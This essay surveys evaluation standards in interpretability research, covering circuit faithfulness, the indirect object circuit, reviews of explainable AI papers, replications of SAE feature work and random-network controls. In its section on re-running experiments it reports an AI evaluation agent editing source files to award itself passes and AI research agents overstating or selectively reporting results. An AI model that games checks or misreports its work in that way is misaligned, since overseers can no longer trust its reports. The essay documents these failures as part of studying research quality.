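# Generalisation and evaluation standards in interpretability research

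## What interpretability studies claim and what it takes to test a claim

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of processing and how it turns an input into an output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Those numbers come without labels, so researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards. Much recent work concerns language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text.

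A typical study examines one behaviour of one model on one kind of sentence, and describes how the model produces that behaviour. The description may be wrong for those sentences, or right for them but wrong for other inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that studies often report results on carefully selected examples and leave out the failures. They also name uses for which selected examples are not enough, such as verifying that a model lacks some capability or guaranteeing safety on inputs nobody has tried.

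### Basic terms

Most readers would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, does the same. Researchers call this the indirect object task, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave".

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a series of layers. An activation is any number or vector the model computes along the way, such as the vector at the second "John" after layer five. A component is a part of the network that researchers can study separately, such as a layer, a neuron or an attention head. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, one head might copy "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the final "to". GPT-2 Small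 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, here supplying the right name.

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. If adding a certain vector to the activations made the model favour women's names, that vector would be a candidate feature for "female name". Single neurons rarely work well as features because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For example, it might rewrite an activation of 1,000 numbers as a sum of 32 features from a dictionary of 8,000. One of those features might be active only on names that have already appeared in the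 text.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. One could train a probe to predict, from the activations at the final "to", whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that later layers use it.

Researchers interfere with a network to find out what it uses. Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the usual replacements. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which is simple but can push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation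 on one other input. Mean and resample ablation both remove what varies across inputs and keep what is constant. For example, an attention head's average activation over many sentences with the same structure still encodes that a name has occurred, but not which name.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on a different input, chosen so that the change in output is informative. The method overlaps with resample ablation. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John", and stores the activation of one head. She then runs the same sentence with John as the giver, where the answer is "Mary", and inserts the stored value. If the output shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that head carries information the model uses to choose between the two names.

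### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give the best-known account of the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and measured GPT-2 Small's performance by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate next token before converting scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

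Wang and colleagues' explanation is a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs twice (John), and output the one left. They then identified heads for each step. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and record the position of the first. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads use that record to reduce how much the Name Mover Heads attend to "John". The Name Mover Heads copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads supply the duplication signal by a second route. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, for reasons the researchers could only guess at. The researchers did not expect the seventh class, Backup Name Mover Heads. When they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these backup heads took over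 the copying.

The full circuit has 26 heads (28 in the abstract of the version listed for ICLR 2023, also titled *Interpretability in the Wild*). To test the circuit, C, Wang and colleagues ran it with every head outside it mean-ablated. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the obvious answer. F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference, and F(M) is the whole model's. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

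A faithful circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. If a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. To test completeness, the researchers removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search for large discrepancies found some of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect.

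Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v after K makes a large difference, as measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Removing K first matters because a backup can hide a head's contribution. Every head passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

A circuit can meet one of the three criteria and fail another. A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads did as well on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1, but removing components at random was enough to show that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to look for the missing heads. The study also measured the 87% with the MLP layers, the network's other main type of component, still running. When the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first,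 the model could not do the task at all. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route names, given that the rest of the network is intact.

Wang and colleagues also predicted from their account that, if the model relies on detecting duplicate names, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence in the middle of the passages about Mary's good day, so that both names occurred twice, the model ranked the wrong name first 23% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

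### Faithfulness as a number

A raw gap in logits is hard to compare across tasks and models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the network with everything ablated. The score is 0 if the circuit's logit difference equals the empty circuit's, and 1 if it equals the full network's.

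Suppose the full network scores 3.0 on the apple sentence, which makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John". The empty circuit scores −1.0. Its score can be negative because the replacement activations may come from a sentence whose right answer is "John". The circuit scores 2.4, so f = (2.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85. The 2022 study's method would give a gap of 0.6 for the same circuit, with the circuit reaching 80% of the full score. Because the two methods give different results, a faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

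The value of f can also fall below 0 or above 1, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. If the circuit above scored 3.4, f would be 1.1. That can happen when ablation removes components that suppress the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Mueller and colleagues observe that some researchers want to find the components that help performance, so a higher value is better, while others want the circuit that behaves like the network, so any departure from 1 is an error. The second interpretation is the right one for explaining a network.

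The choice of replacement input also matters. If the other sentence uses a random name, the circuit only has to distinguish "Mary" from an unrelated name, which is a different task from distinguishing "Mary" from "John". The same circuit can also score quite differently under different kinds of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found for this one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The word "faithfulness" had a broader meaning before researchers used it to score circuits. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use it for how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In one of their examples, a text generator trained on human-written explanations produces sensible-sounding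 reasons for a model's decisions, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to what the model computed. They think it is dangerous to confuse the two properties, because a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They argue that better user performance with explanations is not enough to show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, though the highlights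 have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always have counterexamples, and it is more useful to ask how faithful it is and on which inputs.

The three-step algorithm for indirect objects is highly plausible, but it calls for some care because it is close to what a person would say if asked to solve the puzzle by rule. The 87% is a score for a set of heads, which could preserve the output while working differently from the English description, so the description needs its own tests. Wang and colleagues ran several. For example, they showed that the Name Mover Heads would copy whatever name they attended to more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token Heads, they listed checks that they had not had time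 to make.

No test measures a model's reasoning directly, so each relies on a proxy with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

### How far a claim reaches

Even a faithful explanation supports claims only up to a certain strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, this shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not yet that it has identified *the* refusal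 mechanism or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals.

Claims differ in breadth as well as strength. The indirect object study could support any of these:

- In GPT-2 Small, 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference on sentences from 15 templates.
- GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects by eliminating the repeated name.
- Language models identify indirect objects by eliminating the repeated name.

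The measurements bear directly on the first claim. The second is about a task, which Rai and colleagues describe as a human concept that researchers make concrete by choosing a dataset. The 15 templates cover only some of the many ways English can mention two people and a gift. The third claim is about a population of models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares it to inferring something about human minds from a sample of people, with the added difficulty that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Wang and colleagues made the second claim in their abstract and hoped for something like the third, likening their study to work on model organisms in biology.

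Between the narrow claim and the broad ones there are several places where a finding can fail to carry over:

- New examples. The sentence frame stays and the words change. Mueller and colleagues test for this with names and objects that do not occur in their public data.
- New wording. The task stays and the frame changes, for instance through an extra clause about Mary. The original circuit no longer matches the model on such prompts, as Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found.
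- A related task. In one task that Rai and colleagues use, the prompt puts a key in one box and a rose in another, and the model has to name what one of the boxes holds. This also calls for an item from earlier in the text, and the heads that fetch names may or may not fetch keys.
- A retrained model. Architecture and training data stay the same, and only the random starting values differ. Trott notes that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so a claim about "the ninth head in layer nine" has no reason to survive retraining, while a claim about what some head does might.
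- Another model. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative, they again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of these attended to the two names.

A fair test also needs a network that still shows the behaviour under the new conditions, because a circuit's failure on a task the network itself cannot do is not evidence against the explanation. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small gets 92% of indirect object prompts right, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and almost no addition problems.

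## What reviews and re-runs of published studies found

Reviews can show how often researchers test their explanations, and re-runs can show whether a reported result is reproducible. Most of the large reviews cover explainable AI (XAI), the broad field of methods for making a model's behaviour understandable to people. A typical XAI method produces a heatmap of the parts of an image or text that mattered most to a prediction. Reviews of work on circuits and features are newer and much smaller.

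### How often papers test their explanations

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed explainable AI papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. The reviewers searched titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. They then read the main text of each paper and recorded how each method was evaluated.

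Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Fifty-eight percent included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved domain experts, which comes to about 16 papers.

These figures are better than earlier ones. Nunes and Jannach found that only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Within the newer sample, the share of papers relying on anecdotal evidence also fell over time, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues caution that their choice of conferences may explain part of the improvement.

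The 58% also includes measurements of different things. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness, their term for faithfulness, and coherence, which is close to plausibility. Most papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two of the twelve. When a paper measured just one, it was often coherence. Suppose an image classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the snow, so it would score badly on coherence when compared with a person's outline of the wolf. Readers cannot tell from a coherence score alone whether an explanation matches the model.

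Relying on a single method can also hide problems. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, criticises most studies of models that read DNA for applying one interpretability method and reporting isolated successes. In its benchmark on where regulatory proteins bind to DNA, different methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction, a conflict that a study using only one method would not have revealed.

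Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined how many explainable AI (XAI) papers report a human study. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 XAI papers and preprints. A second search picked out the 253 whose title or abstract contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. Three researchers scored each of these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest reported a human study and 109 did not. The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

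That calculation assumes that none of the 18,001 papers the second search dropped contained a human study, but the researchers did not read those papers to check. To pass the filter, an abstract needed "human", "user" or a close variant just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "user study", "participants" or "survey". The sentence "We ran a user study with 40 radiologists" would therefore not be enough to get an abstract through, and the search would also miss any paper that described its human study only in the main text.

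Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the rate only to 7%, but there is no particular reason to think the error is no larger than that. If one in ten of the dropped papers had a human study, the rate would be about 11%. Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers in their sample, found 22%. Their sample came from leading conferences and Suh and colleagues' came from everywhere, so the rates need not agree, but 0.7% is best treated as a lower bound. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen dropped papers would make it possible to estimate the actual rate.

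Suh and colleagues' results are more solid for the papers they read. Even among the 237 on-topic papers whose abstracts used the language of human evaluation, 46% had not evaluated their method with people. Some papers argued that the method was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with human-labelled data. The human studies were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such answers measure plausibility at best.

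### Causal claims and their assumptions

Papers on circuits usually report interventions such as patching, as well as examples. But an intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Suppose that patching one head in GPT-2 Small changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". To conclude that the model normally relies on this head, a researcher has to assume, among other things, that the patch did not activate another pathway that is normally dormant. Economists call these identification assumptions and expect papers that make causal claims to state them.

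Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether interpretability papers state their identification assumptions, which are the assumptions needed for evidence to support a causal claim. In a first audit of ten papers, none had a section for these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five of the ten presented a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the other assumptions the claim required, and three more did so to some extent. In a second audit of 30 papers, the coders again found no dedicated section. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in this way, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

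Lin and Liu acknowledge most of the audit's weaknesses. They picked the first ten papers by hand, and a single person coded them, so the counts cannot show how common the problem is. For the 30, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. An abstract rarely reveals whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so finding no such section in 30 abstracts is roughly what one would expect whatever the papers contained. The evidence about full texts comes from the first ten.

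The coders also often disagreed. The two agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.26 for this item and 0.43 for the use of validation scores. Another coder also checked the 30 papers for disclosure, and kappa between that coder's labels and the settled ones was only 0.08. Lin and Liu see the disagreement as a sign that authors state their assumptions unclearly. They may be right, but a vague coding rule would also produce low agreement.

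Lin and Liu's verdict on the indirect object study shows how much depends on judgement. They record no test in it that could have counted against its claims. But Wang and colleagues ran a completeness check and reported its failures, and that check appears to test one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list, that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses. Because a paper can test an assumption without giving it a heading, the audit is better evidence that the field lacks the convention for stating assumptions that Lin and Liu want to introduce than that researchers ignore their assumptions.

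### Re-running the experiments

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined code as well as text. It introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and marks each item on a checklist as pass or fail. The agent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

They applied it to 30 research outputs: ten repositories written by human researchers and 20 outputs produced by AI agents. Half of the 20 were attempts to replicate known results, including the indirect object circuit, and half were investigations of open questions such as how a model detects sarcasm. The failure rates therefore mostly describe research by AI agents.

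More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The reproducibility checks cover whether a fresh run gives the same results to within 5%, but also whether each block of code runs without error and whether any block duplicates another, so a project with a correct result can fail because its code is repetitive. The coherence checks cover whether the conclusions match the results and whether the authors justify their choices. The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. All 20 AI-made outputs and four of the ten human ones failed this check, which is 80% of the total, so it could account for the whole coherence figure.

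The counting rule raised the failure rates further, because Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run. If an item wrongly failed sound work 10% of the time, and the runs were independent, three runs would produce at least one false failure 27% of the time. Pass rates rose when Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, though missing statistics remained the most common failure. Other errors made the evaluation too lenient. In early runs the agent sometimes edited the source files so it could award a pass, and it tended to avoid negative verdicts when the checklist was ambiguous.

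Some individual failures are more informative than the rates. In the replication of the indirect object circuit, the research agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% for the published circuit. Another research agent, studying how a model completes acronyms, reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the omission made the result look slightly worse, but a reader could not have known that from the report. One of the human repositories, for a method of erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the analyses in its paper.

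To check MechEvalAgent, three of the study's authors filled in the same checklists by hand, one person per output. They found 87 problems, and the agent caught 67 of them. One of the 20 it missed concerned a neuron whose effect came from a single translation task but was reported as an average over the whole set. The agent also reported 51 problems that the humans had not listed. The human judges rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own system, with no second reviewer for each output. The 51 extra problems are plausible, since many concern code that a busy reviewer would not run, but the evidence that they are correct comes from those ratings.

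MechEvalAgent also ran a lenient test of generalisation. It checked whether a finding held on a new model, whether it held on new data, and whether any new method worked on a similar task. One working example was enough to pass, and the agent had up to three tries at finding a suitable model or dataset. All the failures were in human-written repositories. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code written for one particular architecture, which suggests that some failures came from the software. A pass is also weak evidence of generalisation, because a finding that fails on most models could still get one. For some projects the agent checked only something general, such as whether the early layers of a new model played a similar role, and the human judges considered this insufficient. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee transfer.

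In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of Anthropic's 2024 work on SAEs. Anthropic had reported that SAEs found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that its researchers could steer the model, changing what it wrote by raising or lowering a feature's activation. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download, with publicly available SAEs for each of its 32 layers.

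The basic results replicated. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Increasing the feature's activation changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from margaritas and mojitos to coffee.

Other features matched their labels less well. A language model writes these labels after seeing texts on which the feature is active. One feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", and so also to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature whose label mentioned climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens. The researchers also compared five features from the same layer, all with labels related to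 coffee. For each feature they chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. For three of the five, a different feature responded more strongly to those terms than the intended one did. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in the early ones and had little effect in the late ones.

Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample and present their own examples instead. A few bad labels are enough to refute the claim that labels can be trusted without checking, but they do not show how many labels are bad. The re-run also used a different model, different SAEs and a different labelling system. Any of these could cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove that Anthropic's labels for Claude were wrong. Still, the re-run shows that people who apply the same approach to another model cannot assume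 the labels will be right.

Two careful studies can also disagree because they used different methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Peer review had not exposed the conflict, perhaps because each paper looked sound on its own.

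### Why studies stay narrow

Small models take little compute to study. Patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads once on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs, which is manageable for a model of its size. A model with thousands of heads needs many more runs, and each run takes more compute. Lan and colleagues note that mechanistic work needs fewer resources than other fields, which has let people outside large institutions contribute. Those people usually cannot inspect the leading commercial models. Expert time is also a limit, because researchers have mostly worked out what each head does by hand.

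Sentence templates make measurement simpler. The logit difference suits a task with one right answer and one obvious wrong answer, each a single token, such as "Mary" and "John". If the task were to explain why Mary received the apple, many answers of different lengths would be good, and the researcher would have to decide which wordings count as correct. Templates also help with patching. Moving an activation from one sentence to another requires knowing which positions correspond. In two sentences from the same template, the second name appears in the same place, but ordinary text rarely contains such pairs.

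Researchers who average over prompts get one result to report, but they assume that the model does the task in one way. Suppose a model used one set of heads on half the prompts and a different set on the other half. Patching would show both sets as moderately important on average, and the researcher might publish a single circuit containing both, which would not describe what the model does on any of the prompts. Rai and colleagues give evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Using a single template makes this problem less likely, but it also makes researchers less likely to notice the other mechanisms.

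Researchers can also choose their own measure, since no standard requires a particular score, type of ablation or replacement input. Lan and colleagues point out that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components appear most important. If a researcher tries several measures and reports only the one that gives the clearest result, readers don't see the others. The researcher may still be acting in good faith, because in exploratory work it is often unclear beforehand which measure is appropriate.

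Researchers get little reward for re-examining published results, and a replication or negative result is often not enough for a paper. Lan and colleagues observe that such findings end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where they are easy to lose. Someone who reads only the papers may see the original claim but not the correction. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could attach replications, criticisms and partial results to published work.

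### The dispute over chosen examples

Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's common pitfalls, citing Stephen Casper's 2023 argument against it. One of his targets was feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images in the best-known papers are easy to describe, for instance as cats or car bonnets. Casper suggested looking at random neurons in a public collection of such images, where the typical picture is much harder to interpret. He accepted the use of clear examples to build intuition, but objected to papers that move from one selected example to the next and treat the result as a finding.

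Selective reporting is a particular danger in neural network research because a network has so many parts to choose from. Suppose a researcher tests 20 groups of neurons, none of which does anything interesting, and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group passes is 64%. A network contains far more than 20 groups, and Casper noted that papers on circuits in image models had presented selected circuits without correcting for the number of possibilities. He thought the same problem could apply to the choice of task, since authors seldom explained why they had chosen the tasks they studied.

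Casper also worried about the effect on the field. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will develop methods that do well in the best case, but safety depends on the average or worst case. A person could solve most of the tasks, including the indirect object task, with a short set of rules, so the mechanism was easy to guess. Success on such tasks does not show that the same approach would work on behaviour nobody knows how to program. Casper did give Wang and colleagues credit for their ablation tests.

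His own survey of the field covered every paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in its title. He found four, and judged that none had evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. Selecting papers by title avoids cherry-picking, but four is a very small sample, and he judged them by his own standard.

One reply is that a young field needs room to explore. Lan and colleagues agree that it is healthy for a new field to begin without fixed rules, but they argue that mechanistic interpretability now has enough experience to start adopting some, provided they are minimal and open to revision. Casper did not dispute the value of exploration, but he wanted it to take up a smaller share of the field's effort and wanted researchers to say when they were doing it. The two sides are fairly close on this point. An exploratory paper can present a handful of striking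 neurons as a source of hypotheses, and the criticism applies once its authors, or those who cite them, treat the hypotheses as results.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against sceptics in general, who he thinks overlook its successes. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a leading image classifier by using a new method for tracing a network's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text, later helped researchers design better alternatives to the standard language model architecture. Potts adds that AI researchers have often dismissed areas that later became central, such as neural networks, and he would like interpretability to stay "creative, chaotic".

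These successes are good evidence that interpretability has produced something useful, but they are a weaker answer to Casper. A useful result does not confirm the explanation that led to it, because an idea can lead to a better architecture even if the original explanation was incomplete. The list also includes only successes, with no count of the attempts that led nowhere.

Potts is more critical of the field than his conclusion might suggest. He advises researchers to study problems that matter instead of toy problems, and says he still has no success story to offer on safety. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as is publicly known, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt, without analysing circuits or features. Potts writes that if he had to judge whether a model was safe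 to release, he would rely in the near term on large teams testing its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

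## Controls on networks that have nothing to find

In 2009, researchers used MRI to scan the brain of a dead salmon while they showed it photographs of people in social settings and asked it to judge what those people were feeling. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

The mistake was not correcting for the number of tests. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If 50,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 50 will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive across 50,000 voxels at 5%, each voxel needs a threshold that noise would pass only once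 in a million tests. A corrected analysis will therefore usually find no activity in a dead fish.

A negative control runs a whole method, from data to conclusion, on a system known to lack what the method is supposed to find. If the method finds it anyway, the same finding on a real subject is weak evidence. The salmon study exposed a mistake in the analysis because its subject was dead and had no brain activity to find. Re-running the study would not have exposed the mistake, because the same analysis of another dead fish would probably have returned more voxels.

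In interpretability, the usual counterpart of the salmon is a network whose weights, the numbers that training normally sets, are random. It has the same architecture as the trained network and accepts the same inputs, but it has learned nothing. Researchers call this kind of comparison system a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) lists many methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

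### Saliency maps and probes

As Méloux and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps, the heatmaps typical of explainable AI, can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Suppose a map for a photograph of a bird traces the bird's outline. If the outline is still there once the weights are random, it cannot depend on anything the network had learned about birds. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the map is as plausible as before, but the network no longer has any learned reasoning for it to be faithful to.

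Probes can also appear to succeed when there is nothing to find. Early studies trained them on the activations of random networks and got surprisingly high accuracy. A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn the task without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by keeping the trained network and making the task meaningless. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, on English text labelled with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "apple" might always count as a verb. Knowing English does not help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

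A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the method researchers most often used to regularise probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

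Hewitt and Liang also tried a partly random network, which passed ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the partly random network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe on the partly random network relied more on recognising individual words. Someone looking only at accuracy might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

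Control tasks have their own weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags. In a sense they can, because an activation that identifies the word "apple" also determines which tag "apple" received. A high control score may therefore mean that words are easy to identify from the activations, rather than that the probe is unusually good at memorising.

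Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes, and researchers now design them around the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the effect of position but removed any other link between activations and labels. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284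 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### SAEs trained on random networks

The language models that label SAE features can also score how well the labels fit. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether those scores are higher for a trained transformer than for one with random weights.

They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on activations from layers throughout each model. They compared the trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token where text enters and leaves the model. The third was Pythia before its first training step. They also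 tested the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same token never had the same vector twice, and expected this version to score at chance.

For each SAE they sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B read passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a label for it. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random versions, while the noise version stayed near chance. In the smallest, the random versions scored relatively badly. The trained and random models were also closer to each other than to the noise version on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations.

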